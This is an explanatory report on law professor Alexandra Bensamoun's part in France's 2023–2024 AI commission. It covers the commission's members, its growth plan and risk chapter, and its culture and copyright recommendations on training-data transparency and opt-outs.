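# Alexandra Bensamoun's role on France's Commission de l'intelligence artificielle (2023–2024)

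## What was France's AI commission, and why was Alexandra Bensamoun appointed to it?

The Commission de l'intelligence artificielle was a panel of fifteen experts that advised the French government on artificial intelligence (AI) from September 2023 to March 2024. Its leaders were the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure in Paris. The commission gave its final report, "IA : notre ambition pour la France" ("AI: our ambition for France"), to President Emmanuel Macron on 13 March 2024. Alexandra Bensamoun, a professor of intellectual property and digital law at Université Paris-Saclay, was one of the fifteen members. She was the only one whom the prime minister's office linked to the Ministry of Culture when it announced the members.

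### Creation and mandate

Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne promised the commission to a business audience on 28 August 2023 and installed it on 19 September. France had had a national AI strategy since 2018, but generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT, which produce text, images or sound on request) had since changed the field. Borne gave the members six months to make concrete proposals for adapting the strategy, according to her office's press release, Hôtel de Matignon's *La Première ministre, Élisabeth Borne, a installé le premier comité de l'intelligence* (2023). Although Borne installed the commission and set the deadline, Bensamoun later spoke of a report that the President had ordered, in the parliamentary hearing transcribed in Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 46* (2024).

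The commission went by other names at first. Adami, a performers' rights society, called it a "strategic council" in its 7 September statement, *Annonce de la ministre de la Culture sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2023). Borne installed it as the "comité de l'intelligence artificielle générative" (generative AI committee). By March 2024 it had become the Commission de l'intelligence artificielle, and the English edition of its report, French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024), uses that name even when referring to September 2023. It is unclear why the name changed, but dropping "generative" suits the breadth of the final report, which covers topics from computing power to health data.

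### Who sat on it

Two co-chairs and thirteen other members made up the commission. The grouping below follows the job titles in the government's announcement.

| Background | Members |
|---|---|
| Technology and industry | Joëlle Barral (Google), Nozha Boujemaa (Decathlon; also co-chair of the OECD's AI expert group), Bernard Charlès (Dassault Systèmes), Luc Julia (expert in generative AI), Yann Le Cun (Meta), Arthur Mensch (Mistral), Cédric O (consultant, former digital minister) |
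| Computer science research | Isabelle Ryl (PRAIRIE, a Paris AI research institute), Gaël Varoquaux |
| Digital policy and open government | Gilles Babinet (Conseil national du numérique), Martin Tisné (Open Government Partnership) |
| Economics | Philippe Aghion, co-chair |
| Higher education | Anne Bouverot, co-chair |
| Trade union | Franca Salis-Madinier (CFDT Cadres) |
| Law | Alexandra Bensamoun |

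These categories overlap, since Le Cun and Barral are scientists who work for companies, but close to half the panel came from technology and industry. O had also been a co-founder and shareholder of the French AI company Mistral since April 2023, as the chair of a later hearing pointed out in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026). The panel therefore included two founders of the same AI company, which exposed the panel to complaints about conflicts of interest.

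### How it worked

Fifteen rapporteurs, including general rapporteurs Arno Amabile and Cyprien Canivenc, assisted the members. The commission set its own programme of work. Its members and rapporteurs served in a personal capacity, for their expertise in AI. Bouverot told parliament at a hearing that they met on Fridays at the Collège de France (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 188*, 2024).

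By its own count, the commission held 23 plenary sessions and 600 hearings with experts and stakeholders. (Bouverot spoke of more than 600 people heard, rather than 600 hearings.) Another 200 people or bodies approached it unprompted, and 7,000 people contributed to a citizens' consultation on an app called Agora. The plenaries took place over 25 weeks, close to the weekly rhythm the commission described. The hearings averaged 24 a week, so most must have taken place outside the plenaries, presumably shared out among members and rapporteurs. It is hard to trace one member's influence from these totals because they don't include who heard whom.

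The members gave the report their "general approval", and the French Artificial Intelligence Commission described its recommendations as "a majority consensus", so some members may have disagreed on particular points. A member's name in the report is therefore weak evidence that they supported any given recommendation, and even weaker evidence that they wrote it.

### The legal terms

Bensamoun's field is copyright. Four terms from it recur below, and one example illustrates them all. Suppose a photographer puts a series of pictures on a public website, and a company wants to use them to build an image generator.

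*Copyright* gives the photographer exclusive rights over the pictures, including the right to decide who may copy them or show them to the public. An AI model learns from training data (texts, images, sounds and other material), and assembling that data requires copying it. Under copyright alone, the company would need the photographer's permission, and the photographer could refuse or set a price.

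The *text and data mining exception* changes this. The EU's 2019 copyright directive, quoted in Maurel's *TDM et IA* (2025), defines text and data mining as the automated analysis of digital material to find patterns, trends and correlations. Maurel explains that this practice can conflict with copyright, and that without an exception a miner would face complex negotiations with many rights holders. Article 4 of the directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for such analysis, for any purpose, including a commercial one, so the company may copy the pictures without asking or paying.

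It may do so only until the photographer objects. This objection, called the *opt-out*, removes the pictures from the exception, so the company needs permission again. A separate rule in Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions that mine for scientific research, and rights holders cannot opt out of it.

The last term, the *transparency obligation*, refers to a requirement in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. Providers of general-purpose models must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. Without some disclosure of this kind, a photographer who has opted out has little way of knowing whether a company complied. Bensamoun made much the same argument to members of the National Assembly on 20 March 2024. She said that developers had trained on some works without permission or payment, and that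 rights holders could exercise their rights only if they knew which sources a developer had used. The obligation was still a draft under negotiation in Brussels when Borne installed the commission.

### Bensamoun's work before September 2023

Bensamoun came to AI from copyright law. Her doctoral thesis examined the dialogue between legislators and judges in copyright law as technology changed, according to her Université Paris-Saclay profile, *Alexandra Bensamoun* (2025). She became a lecturer at Université Paris-Sud (now Paris-Saclay) in 2007 and ran its intellectual property research centre from 2013 to 2016. She became a professor at Rennes in 2016 and returned to the Paris-Saclay group in 2021 through its Évry campus. She also sat on the executive committee of DATAIA, Paris-Saclay's AI institute, from its creation, and credits the computer scientists and other researchers there with improving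 her legal analysis.

Bensamoun wrote *Droit de l'intelligence artificielle* with the law professor Grégoire Loiseau. First published in 2019, it was one of the first comprehensive treatments of AI law in French. Cairn.info, a French academic publishing platform, lists a 2022 treatise by her on the same subject.

Bensamoun worked for the state through the Conseil supérieur de la propriété littéraire et artistique (CSPLA), which advises the Ministry of Culture on copyright. She was a "qualified person" there, meaning an expert who holds a seat in her own right. According to the biography in Université de Genève's *Alexandra Bensamoun*, she led several CSPLA missions, including one on the liability of technical intermediaries and one on the right of communication to the public. Two others were directly relevant to the commission's subject.

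The first was on AI and culture. Bensamoun chaired the mission with Joëlle Farchy, a professor at Université Paris 1, and they delivered their final report, *Mission intelligence artificielle et culture* (Bensamoun and Farchy, 2020), in January 2020, nearly three years before ChatGPT appeared. According to the Ministère de la Culture's *Communiqué de presse publication du rapport sur l'intelligence artificielle*, they split the legal problem in two. "Upstream", they considered whether the new text and data mining exceptions were relevant to the works that feed an AI system, and "downstream", whether anyone could own the output. They thought existing law could cover AI-made works if courts reinterpreted its criteria, with a special right as a fallback if practice showed a need for one. On the economic side, they treated access to data as a source of competitive advantage and raised transparency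 as a condition for sharing revenue fairly with rights holders.

The second mission, which began in June 2020, was narrower and more technical. Bensamoun chaired it, and Yohann Bouquerel of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, was rapporteur. *Transposition des exceptions de fouille de textes et de données* (Bensamoun and Bouquerel, 2020) advised on how to write Articles 3 and 4 of the directive into French law, as France was required to do. They proposed putting the main principles in statute and leaving the detailed conditions to regulations, according to the Ministère de la Culture's *Mission du CSPLA sur les exceptions de fouille de textes*. They also wanted a charter of good practice for text and data mining in research, and they wanted Hadopi, then France's online piracy authority, to take on monitoring technical locks on works, settling disputes over research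 mining and overseeing the charter.

Neither report committed the CSPLA or the ministry. But by 2023 Bensamoun had spent several years working, at the government's request, on the rule that would decide whether AI developers needed permission to copy French works, so she was probably better prepared for that question than most lawyers.

### Why she was appointed

The government's announcement listed Bensamoun as "professor of law, qualified person at the CSPLA (Ministry of Culture)". It gave each member's job title but did not explain why they were chosen. Bensamoun was probably chosen to represent culture, since Borne's office said that Borne had brought together people from culture, business, technology and research, and Bensamoun's was the only title on the list related to culture.

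On the day of the commission's installation, the Ministère de la Culture (2023) announced that Minister Rima Abdul Malak was forming a separate group of five experts on AI in the cultural sector, and that Bensamoun would bring its work to the interministerial commission. The other four were the economist Antonin Bergeaud, the songwriter Benoît Carré, Bruno Patino, president of the broadcaster Arte, and Marion Carré, founder of a company that supplies AI to cultural institutions. The group's agenda covered AI's uses in creation, the legal regime for copyright, the reliability of information, the promotion of French-language works, and the effect on creative jobs. Only Bensamoun sat on both bodies, and her role as the link between them, together with her expertise, is the most likely reason for her appointment.

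Under the commission's rules, members served in a personal capacity, but Bensamoun told the National Assembly that she had been the representative of the culture and media sector among its fifteen members. In practice, she seems to have been both an independent academic and the person one ministry relied on to speak for its sector.

She went further at a hearing on 6 June 2024, minuted in Ville de Paris' *L'IA et la propriété intellectuelle* (2024). She told councillors and city staff that she had been the commission's only lawyer and the only member with a feel ("fibre") for culture, information, media and democracy. She said the economy ministry ran the commission, which was much more an economic and industrial committee than a cross-cutting one.

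The list of members supports the first claim, since nobody else on it has a legal post. The claim doesn't cover the rapporteurs, whom the report names without giving their professions. The second claim is too strong. Bouverot chaired Séries Mania, a television festival, which the culture ministry mentioned but the prime minister's office did not. Tisné had co-founded the Open Government Partnership, so Bensamoun was probably not the only member interested in democracy. It would be fair to call her the only member who specialised in culture and media.

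Bensamoun's description of the panel as economic and industrial seems about right. Many of its members came from companies, and Aghion's statement at the launch set out an agenda of growth, jobs, inequality and the investment gap with the United States and China. He did not include culture, although Bouverot mentioned cultural experience among the members' strengths. Bensamoun also had a stake in the subject, since by June 2024 she was working for the culture minister on implementing the transparency obligation. She acknowledged that the members' differing positions had not always made things simple.

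### What the creative industries wanted

Adami, which represents performers, pressed for them to have a voice before the commission existed. It wrote to Abdul Malak over the summer, in solidarity with American artists and screenwriters, and welcomed the culture group when she announced it in early September. Adami thought head-on opposition to AI was bound to fail, and hoped the group would be heard in proportion to what was at stake. At that point it understood the group to be part of the main panel. The ministry later described the group as working alongside the panel, which made Bensamoun's seat on the panel more important.

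A much broader coalition wrote to Borne about the draft AI Act on 29 September. More than seventy organisations signed Collectif de la création et des industries culturelles' *AI ACT* (2023), among them the main societies of composers, screenwriters and visual artists, publishers' and booksellers' associations, press bodies, film producers and several trade unions. In May the European Parliament had added a requirement that generative AI providers publish a summary of their use of copyrighted works. The signatories welcomed this but thought it far too weak. They wanted full transparency, with a detailed list of the works used and their sources that rights holders could consult. They also urged France to support the Parliament's text in the final negotiations and not to rally other member states against it.

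They argued that authors could not enforce their rights because generative AI systems were "black boxes". An author could not learn whether or when a developer had used a book or a song, and so could not tell whether the developer had respected an opt-out. They asked for no new intellectual property rules, only for the means to apply the existing ones and, later, a share of the value that AI companies created from their works. They answered the objection that such duties would make France miss its chance in AI by saying that developers could easily keep records of their training data. They gave no cost estimate for this, and developers were most likely to dispute this part of the argument. The final AI Act requires a summary, which is less than the list they had asked for.

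The signatories sent copies to the economy, culture and digital ministers and to Thierry Breton, the European commissioner for the internal market. They also sent one to Aghion and Bouverot, ten days after the commission began its work.

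## What did the March 2024 report recommend, and how did it treat the risks of AI?

The March 2024 report was mainly a plan for economic growth. In its 25 recommendations, the commission called for about €5 billion a year in public investment over five years. It took many risks of AI seriously, including disinformation, bias and the concentration of power in a few companies, but regarded a threat to human survival as hypothetical.

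### The economic argument

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission described AI as an unavoidable technological revolution and compared it with electricity. It expected neither mass unemployment nor automatic growth. It worried most that France and Europe would miss out, as they had with earlier digital technology. By its count, only ten of the world's 100 largest technology companies were European at the end of 2023. The United States invested 20 times as much in AI as France did, or three to four times as much after adjusting for the size of their economies. Twelve companies had built the 30 most accurate foundation models (large general models that developers adapt to many tasks). Three of those companies were European, including two from France.

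The commission estimated AI's possible economic gains by comparing it with earlier technologies. If AI raised productivity as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, annual French productivity growth would rise by 1.3 percentage points. If its effect matched that of the American digital boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, the rise would be 0.8 points. These gains would add between €250 billion and €420 billion to GDP over ten years. The commission also said AI could double French growth, but this matches only the top of the range, since the commission put growth without AI at 1.35% a year.

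The extra growth would stop once the whole economy had adopted AI. Growth could rise permanently if AI also sped up research and invention, but the commission thought that effect was impossible to quantify. Later passages in the English edition refer back to a gain of €500 billion and to 1.5 points a year, but neither figure appears in the original calculation.

The evidence on jobs was more direct, because it came from French companies. Using a survey by Insee, the national statistics office, the commission compared 321 companies that adopted AI between 2018 and 2020 with 897 that did not. Employment grew faster in the companies that adopted AI, mostly because they created new jobs. However, companies that used AI for marketing or administration cut mid-level administrative and commercial jobs. The commission admitted that companies using AI might have grown at their competitors' expense.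 The data end in 2021, before ChatGPT, so they are of little use for judging the effects of generative AI. For that, the commission relied on a few early studies, one of which found that American freelancers lost work and income after ChatGPT's launch.

The co-chairs defended the plan's cost before Parliament on 26 March 2024 (OPECST, *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot*, 2024). OPECST is the joint office through which deputies and senators assess scientific and technological choices. Aghion said that France had committed about €3 billion of public money to AI over eight years, so the plan would raise annual spending roughly thirteenfold. He called this realistic because it amounted to 0.3% of public spending, which he expected to grow by more than €200 billion in five years anyway. He argued that the government would only have to choose which spending should grow faster, and that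 investment in AI would later help repay the public debt.

Senator Christine Lavarde, who co-chaired the hearing, asked whether the public finances could sustain the plan, and Senator David Ros pointed to cuts the government had just announced in research and higher education. Aghion's argument depended on the government putting AI ahead of other spending, and the cuts were a sign that it might not.

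### The 25 recommendations

The commission grouped its main proposals into six lines of action.

| Line of action | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Training | Public debates and "AI cafés"; AI teaching across higher education; lifelong training; talks between employers and workers on how to use AI |
| Investment | A €10 billion "France & AI" fund; tax changes to steer savings towards innovation |
| Computing power | A joint European order for computing power; public guarantees of use for new computing centres; a tax credit for companies that rent computing power in France |
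| Data | Easier access to health data; a wider mandate for the CNIL, the data protection authority; infrastructure for training on cultural works while respecting copyright |
| Research | An "AI exception" that frees public researchers from administrative constraints; higher pay; twice the public resources for AI research |
| World governance | A World AI Organization; an international fund; a scheme to share computing power with developing countries |

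Some recommendations don't fit neatly under these headings, such as those for more research on AI's effects on jobs (recommendation 2), support for open AI systems (4) and a lower environmental impact (5). Four others (8, 16, 17 and 21) deal with culture and copyright. Of the seven priorities Bouverot picked out for Parliament, six matched the six lines of action and the seventh was culture.

The three largest costs were €7.7 billion for semiconductors, €5.5 billion for public digital services and €3.6 billion for investment in companies, together about two-thirds of the €25 billion total. The semiconductor figure is surprising, since the executive summary mentions an electronics industry for AI in only one sentence, at the end of its passage on computing power. It may also have been too small. At the hearing, the deputy Alexandre Sabatou noted that the American chip designer Nvidia had spent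 €7.4 billion on research and development in 2023 alone, and asked how France could build a new industry with the sums proposed. Neither co-chair answered directly, although Aghion had said earlier that Europe should aim for the next generations of chips.

The "France & AI" fund was meant to draw in private money. Aghion told OPECST that the state would provide €3 billion and private investors €7 billion. Most of the private share would come from large companies, because France has no American-style pension funds.

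The commission projected that by 2034 France would need 56,000 people a year for jobs developing AI, and another 25,000 to apply it in fields such as health or law. Specialised courses had fewer than 17,000 places in 2021, so the number of places would have to at least triple. The commission assumed that hiring would keep growing as it had between 2019 and 2022, which is a short period on which to base a ten-year forecast.

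Bensamoun said that training was the one subject that had united all the members, despite their different backgrounds. According to the June 2024 minutes published by Ville de Paris, she called for AI awareness "from nursery school to retirement homes" and admitted that this had shocked some people. As an example, she suggested showing a realistic AI-generated photograph of an elephant with wings to a three-year-old, who could learn from it that a convincing image isn't necessarily true. Bouverot had also told Parliament that awareness should start in nursery school.

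The proposals on health data met more resistance. The commission wanted to abolish some of the authorisations researchers need before using such data. Senator Sonia de La Provôté objected that the report seemed to treat protection as an obstacle. She argued that it would be less of an obstacle if lawmakers settled the ethical and legal questions early. Bouverot replied that the CNIL would keep its protective role, but that checks could come after the fact, with researchers responsible for following the rules. Without such a change, she said, France might end up using treatments developed mostly elsewhere.

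### Risks in the report

The commission devoted a chapter to the question "Should we be afraid of AI?" and answered no, while calling for vigilance. It sorted the risks into three groups:

- **Imperfection:** errors, bias, leaks of confidential information and breaches of intellectual property.
- **Malicious use:** cybercrime, disinformation, mass surveillance and biological weapons.
- **Systemic risks:** disruption of the labour market, concentration of power, loss of cultural diversity and "critical emergent behavior", meaning dangerous abilities or conduct that developers did not intend.

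The commission thought precautions should depend on how AI is used, since a tool in healthcare carries different risks from one in advertising. This approach is harder to apply to a general-purpose model than to a tool with one purpose, because the same model may serve hospitals, banks and schools at once. The commission also wanted France to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems itself, so that it could spot new risks early.

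The commission wrote that today's AI would not cause human extinction. It said that no system could yet surpass people at every task and that the more extreme scenarios might never happen. It concluded that these scenarios should not dominate France's approach to AI, but that they did justify preparing for new risks.

#### Open models

The commission was more confident about open models, which others can download and modify. It concluded that they posed no significant additional risk compared with closed ones, which are available only through the developer's own service. It argued that users could already get around some of the safeguards on closed models, and cited a study by RAND, an American research institute, which found that models gave would-be makers of biological weapons little more help than an internet search. Open models did cut the cost of producing disinformation by 70%, according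 to another study, and they made non-consensual images easier to create. But the commission reasoned that restricting new models would not remove the danger, because models capable of both were already widely available.

The commission also saw benefits in open models. Outsiders can inspect them and help fix them, companies can adapt them without training their own from scratch, and new competitors can enter the market more easily. It therefore recommended public support for open systems and for third parties to evaluate them.

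The argument that restrictions would come too late is weak because it holds only for abilities that open models already had in early 2024. A later model might have dangerous abilities that no open model has yet, and its developer could not recall it once people had downloaded it.

Evidence from late 2026 is mixed. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, November 2026). Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said that the attacks were faster and cheaper but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Open models seem to have made attacks cheaper, but they were not the only models attackers used.

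#### Machines that surpass people

In another chapter, the commission said France should prepare for AI smarter than people. It expected machines to overtake humans in more and more areas. By the end of the decade, it thought, AI assistants would probably support people in every task, at work and at home. It expected robots to take longer, because the physical world is complicated and driverless cars had already fallen behind schedule. Above all, the commission thought the change would be gradual.

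The commission did not say when machines would overtake people, so its forecast is hard to test. It expected models to acquire skills, including mathematics, gradually over "the months, years and decades to come". Two and a half years later, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours (*Why would you ruin your career?*, Live Science, September 2026). The commission was right about the direction, but progress in mathematics has been at the fast end of what it allowed for.

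### World governance

The commission proposed three international measures. The first was a World AI Organization, which a coalition of like-minded countries would create. It would share scientific findings about AI, set binding standards for AI systems and define how to audit them. Governments, companies and civil society, including researchers and trade unions, would have a say in running it.

The second was an International Fund for Public Interest AI, with €500 million a year for free and open AI services, independent research, and innovation in areas such as health and the environment. The third was "1% AI", in which international players investing in computing power would commit to offering 1% of it to developing countries.

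The commission counted at least fifty international forums on AI and saw 2024 as a chance to bring many of them together. It considered existing climate and energy bodies as models but thought none was good enough. Standards set by the coalition it proposed would bind only members, and the commission's own figures show that American companies dominate the market. Unless the United States joined, the organisation would have little control over the most powerful systems.

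Bouverot told Parliament that the next world AI summit, which France was to host, could be an opportunity to promote the plan.

### Bensamoun's view of the risks

Bensamoun set out her own position at the Paris hearing of 6 June 2024. She began and ended with the phrase "dédiaboliser sans idéaliser" (to stop demonising AI without idealising it), which is also the title of the report's first part. Her use of the phrase shows that she agreed with the report's general approach, though she may not have coined it. In her view, AI was not a person, would not solve all of society's problems and would not end humanity.

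Bensamoun was more dismissive of existential risk than the report was. According to the Ville de Paris minutes, she said that people had raised such "extreme positions" at an AI summit in London to justify stopping AI. A footnote in the minutes links to a commercial conference, but she probably meant the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. If so, her description was unfair, because the declaration that France and other governments signed there warned of potentially catastrophic harm but did not call for a halt.

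Bensamoun wanted attention to go to harms already happening. She listed violations of people's rights over their image, voice, property and personal data, and pointed out that these are fundamental rights the law must uphold. Her examples included the actress Scarlett Johansson, who had refused to lend her voice to an AI system and then heard one with a voice strikingly like hers, and videos in which Michael Jackson, who died in 2009, appeared to sing another artist's songs. She also warned that employees had entered trade secrets and personal data into generative AI tools and lost control of that information.

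These are strong reasons to act on present harms, but they do not show that future risks are small. A government can both protect performers' voices and test advanced models for dangerous abilities, as the commission recommended when it called for evaluation.

Her second main point was that people should never set regulation against innovation, which she compared to setting glasses against shoes. She argued that the two aims were not rivals because everyone wanted both competitive European companies and the preservation of European values. In the report, the commission took a somewhat different view, warning that excessive public intervention could harm innovation and deprive people of its benefits. Bensamoun herself acknowledged some tension when she explained the heavy lobbying against the AI Act by comparing the law to a speed limit, which makes drivers arrive later. Her claim is more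 convincing about goals than about trade-offs, because a society can want both safety and speed and still have to give up some of one for the other.

Thaima Samman, a lawyer and former Microsoft employee who spoke after her, agreed with most of what she said. But Samman added that making fundamental rights and innovation compatible takes work and a good grasp of both.

### The counter-report

Critics answered the commission with a counter-report called *IA : nos craintes pour la France* ("AI: our fears for France"), a play on the original title. They accused the commission of dismissing expert warnings without argument and accused named members of conflicts of interest.

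#### Expert warnings

The first accusation is largely fair. The commission did give reasons for its calm about current systems, including the RAND study and the limits of existing models. It also compared fears of AI with earlier fears about trains and electricity, some imaginary and some justified. But it did not explain why experts feared losing control of future AI, and so never answered them. Nor did it support its claim that AI would surpass people gradually, or explain why gradual progress would be safe. These omissions are more serious because the commission itself expected machines to surpass people in many areas, and the limits of today's systems offer little reassurance about such machines.

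The critics also caught a factual error. The commission described a statement from spring 2023 that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but its footnote cites "Pause Giant AI Experiments", an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published that March. The Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement in May. The letter called on laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months, whereas the statement proposed no specific measure. This confusion suggests that the commission did not study the warnings closely.

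The commission did, however, give severe risks some attention. Its list of risks includes "critical emergent behavior," and it wanted binding international standards and national capacity to evaluate advanced models.

#### Conflicts of interest

The second accusation is harder to judge. Some members clearly had a stake in the outcome, above all Mistral's two founders, Mensch and O, and Le Cun of Meta. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission named Mistral and Meta as companies that had partly opened their models, found no significant added risk in open models, and recommended public support for them. A French developer such as Mistral could also expect to benefit from the investment fund and the tax credit for computing power. In the chapter on its methods, the commission lists its members without their employers and promises independence from the government and Parliament, but does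 not mention independence from companies.

Other parts of the report went against members' interests. The commission blamed the American technology giants, including Google and Facebook, for discouraging new competitors, and it wanted tougher competition policy. Barral worked for Google, which the commission noted no longer published its leading models openly. The text therefore shows that some members stood to gain from particular recommendations, but not that their interests shaped the commission's decisions. Bensamoun, by contrast, listed only posts at a university, the Ministry of Culture and UNESCO in June 2024.

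The parliamentary hearing did little to settle either accusation, since nobody asked about human extinction or the members' business interests and neither co-chair brought them up. Stéphane Piednoir, the senator who chaired OPECST, opened it by calling for less science fiction and more action. Bouverot spoke of "reasoned optimism" and named societal and environmental risks, and later discussed deepfakes and fraud. She said the commission regretted not having covered the environment better. She also called for places to research the risks of AI and mentioned an institute on AI and society, independent of the big technology companies, that the École normale supérieure had just founded with Université Paris Dauphine.

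## What did the report say about culture and copyright, and how much of it is Bensamoun's work?

Culture accounts for four of the commission's 25 recommendations and about 0.4% of the plan's cost. The most important of the four, on the transparency of training data, had no budget. Bensamoun probably shaped these passages more than any other member, but the commission never said who drafted them. The report's text on copyright is more cautious than her descriptions of it.

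### The four recommendations

| Recommendation | Lead ministry | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Train creative professions in AI, from the first years of higher education onwards | Higher Education and Research; Culture | €20 million |
| 16. Build a technical platform to connect AI developers with holders of cultural heritage data | Culture | €35 million |
| 17. Implement and evaluate the AI Act's transparency obligations, with standards and suitable infrastructure | Culture | €0 |
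| 21. Help culture and the media adopt AI, limit the gap between large and small players, and combat misinformation | Culture | €60 million |

The culture measures come to €115 million in total. The commission put the whole plan at €27 billion over five years in its cost table, slightly more than the €5 billion a year it quoted elsewhere. Digital public services alone were to receive almost fifty times as much as culture.

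However, cost is a poor guide to the importance of recommendation 17. Requiring developers to disclose their sources costs the state very little, because developers do the work, but it may determine whether they pay rights holders at all. The cost estimate of zero was probably still too low, because the commission also wanted technical standards for disclosure and opt-outs, which somebody has to write and maintain.

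On 20 March 2024, a week after the commission submitted its report, Bensamoun presented the report's proposals on culture to the National Assembly's committee on culture and education. Ségolène Amiot, a deputy from the left-wing party La France insoumise, objected that only one of the 25 proposals protected copyright and that it was very vague, according to the Assembly's transcript. She was right about the wording of that proposal, recommendation 17, which sets no deadline, format or penalty, but the commission was more specific in the accompanying chapter.

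### Artists and the media

The commission expected AI to help some artists and replace others. It compared generative AI with earlier software for music and images, and named artists who already worked with it. It thought human work would become rarer and more distinctive as AI output multiplied, and saw this as a reason to identify, protect and pay fairly for that work. But it called AI an "existential challenge" for many writers, translators and actors. It worried especially about supplementary income, because losing it makes a creative career harder to start.

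By the commission's figures, culture and media provide 4% of French jobs, and 40% of artistic and cultural jobs are in other industries, such as advertising, luxury goods and car design. Artists in these other industries were the most exposed to AI, and translators and voice artists were already losing work. In Recommendation 8, the commission proposed training. This should help a graphic designer who can use AI to work faster, but it offers much less to a dubbing actor if a studio can replace the actor's voice altogether.

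The commission feared a vicious circle in the media. Websites can use AI to rewrite newspapers' articles without credit or payment. As verified reporting becomes scarcer, AI models learn from more social media posts and doctored news sites, and their answers get worse. Large media groups could sign licensing deals or sue, as the *New York Times* had done, but smaller ones had fewer options. The commission wanted AI-generated content clearly labelled, but acknowledged that readers find labelled content less credible, even though not all of it is false.

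With recommendation 21, the commission hoped to keep AI from widening the gap between large and small companies. It wanted to support both French firms that build specialised tools, such as image processing for film studios, and small cultural businesses that might otherwise fall behind.

### Heritage collections

France has a large collection of digitised books, newspapers, recordings and broadcasts, thanks largely to a legal deposit rule that dates from the reign of François I in the sixteenth century. The commission wanted AI developers to use more of this heritage, because models trained mostly on English perform less well in French and absorb American references. The commission gave the example of the first aeroplane flight, which ChatGPT credited to the Wright brothers but a French person would credit to Clément Ader.

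However, the state cannot simply hand over the deposited works, because publishers and producers keep their rights in them. Bensamoun told the deputies that the legal deposit "does not belong to us". The commission also noted that France's international commitments rule out opening the deposit to developers.

The platform in recommendation 16 would therefore start with works free of copyright. The national library, the national broadcasting archive (INA) and the culture ministry could act as trusted third parties for a register of available content. Bensamoun said at the hearing that once rights holders trusted the platform, they could add protected works, record their opt-outs and sell licences, possibly for whole catalogues. She hoped the state would pay for the platform and wanted it running within a year, which she admitted was very ambitious.

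The first stage could add little contemporary French, since copyright in a book normally lasts for 70 years after the author's death. Developers would need to get the rights holders' agreement or rely on the text and data mining exception to use recent works.

### The copyright argument

The commission did not propose to repeal the text and data mining exception, so a developer may train a model on articles from a small publisher's online magazine until the publisher opts out. After that, the publisher can refuse permission or negotiate a price.

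In practice, the publisher can't see the training data, so it can't tell whether the developer complied and has no evidence to take to court. A developer that can copy undetected has little reason to buy a licence. The exception requires lawful access, so it doesn't cover a pirated copy of the magazine, but the publisher can't act until it finds out that the developer used one. The commission concluded that without transparency the opt-out "is deprived of its meaning".

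On the morning of the hearing, France's competition authority announced a €250 million fine against Google for failing to negotiate in good faith with press publishers over payment for their content. The deputy Jérémie Patrier-Leitus said Google had also not warned publishers that it would use some of their content to train its chatbot, Bard.

Opting out is also hard in itself. Tristan Azzi, a copyright professor who testified alongside Bensamoun, called the right extremely difficult to exercise. A photographer can embed a name and conditions of use in an image file, but social networks and some smaller press publishers often erase that information when they post it. Bensamoun made the same point about works that a third party puts online. The commission proposed a standard way to opt out and suggested recording opt-outs on the heritage platform. A central record seems to offer better protection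 than embedded information, because reposting the work doesn't erase it.

The commission had an industrial reason to care about copyright. French rights holders were opting out in growing numbers, and the commission feared that models without French content would become less reliable and more stereotyped. A publisher that knew which developers were using its magazine could refuse one and sell a licence to another. On this reasoning, transparency could bring more French material into AI models, though publishers might instead refuse everyone or ask for more than a start-up can pay. The commission acknowledged in its introduction that protecting cultural works limits the presence of French in AI models.

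It also made a concession to developers. They would have to state publicly that they had used protected works and say whom rights holders could contact, but if confidentiality required it, they could give the details only on request to people "with an interest in the matter". This could be a serious obstacle for the magazine publisher, which may have to show that a developer used its articles before it can ask whether the developer used them. Even if the phrase is read broadly, the publisher would have to approach each developer separately.

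The AI Act's obligation covers only general-purpose models, so specialised models were another gap. The commission wanted regular reviews of whether this limit still made sense, but it did not ask to extend the obligation immediately.

In September 2023, the creative industries had asked for a detailed list of works that rights holders could consult. The commission offered them less than that, but they still welcomed its report. In *Commission IA* (2024), the Collectif de la création et des industries culturelles greeted the report with relief, called it "balanced" and singled out its recommendation on transparency. It also offered to help the European Commission design the summary that developers would have to publish under the AI Act. The signatories probably cared more about that summary than about anything in a French advisory report, since developers would be legally bound to provide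 it.

### The market in "white" data

The commission hoped that transparency would create a market in "white" data, meaning works that developers can use without legal risk. It thought this could give Europe an advantage, because it expected American developers to spend years in court over "fair use", the doctrine that allows some copying without permission.

Even if that forecast is right, the uncertainty may not help Europe much, because a rich American company can keep training models while it fights lawsuits.

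The commission feared three outcomes if Europe did not make a strong collective effort. Cultural data might become affordable only to a few wealthy developers. Developers might train on purely American material, which the commission called "cultural submersion". A black or grey market might develop, for example in synthetic datasets that reproduce the characteristics of pirated works without containing the works themselves.

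Licensing could make the first of these outcomes more likely, since a price that Google can pay may be too high for a French start-up. The commission wanted public and private data warehouses, records of who owns which rights, and ways to pay rights holders. It did not say who would set the prices or whether small developers would pay less.

The report explained that one work may add very little to a model, but a whole collection can be very valuable. A small publisher would therefore probably get better terms by joining a larger catalogue. The commission's example of a large collection was INA's legal deposit, which it said was 100 times the size of Common Crawl, a partial copy of the internet that developers often use for training. This was an awkward choice, because the commission had just explained that developers could not freely use the legal deposit.

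### Evidence for Bensamoun's influence

Bensamoun had the expertise to write the report's passages on culture and copyright, though that doesn't show that she wrote them. She was the commission's only lawyer, by her own account, and had advised the culture ministry through the CSPLA since 2018. She was also a UNESCO expert on its 2005 convention on the diversity of cultural expressions, according to Cairn.info's *Why and how should artificial intelligence be regulated?* (2025). The commission's fear of cultural submersion falls within that field.

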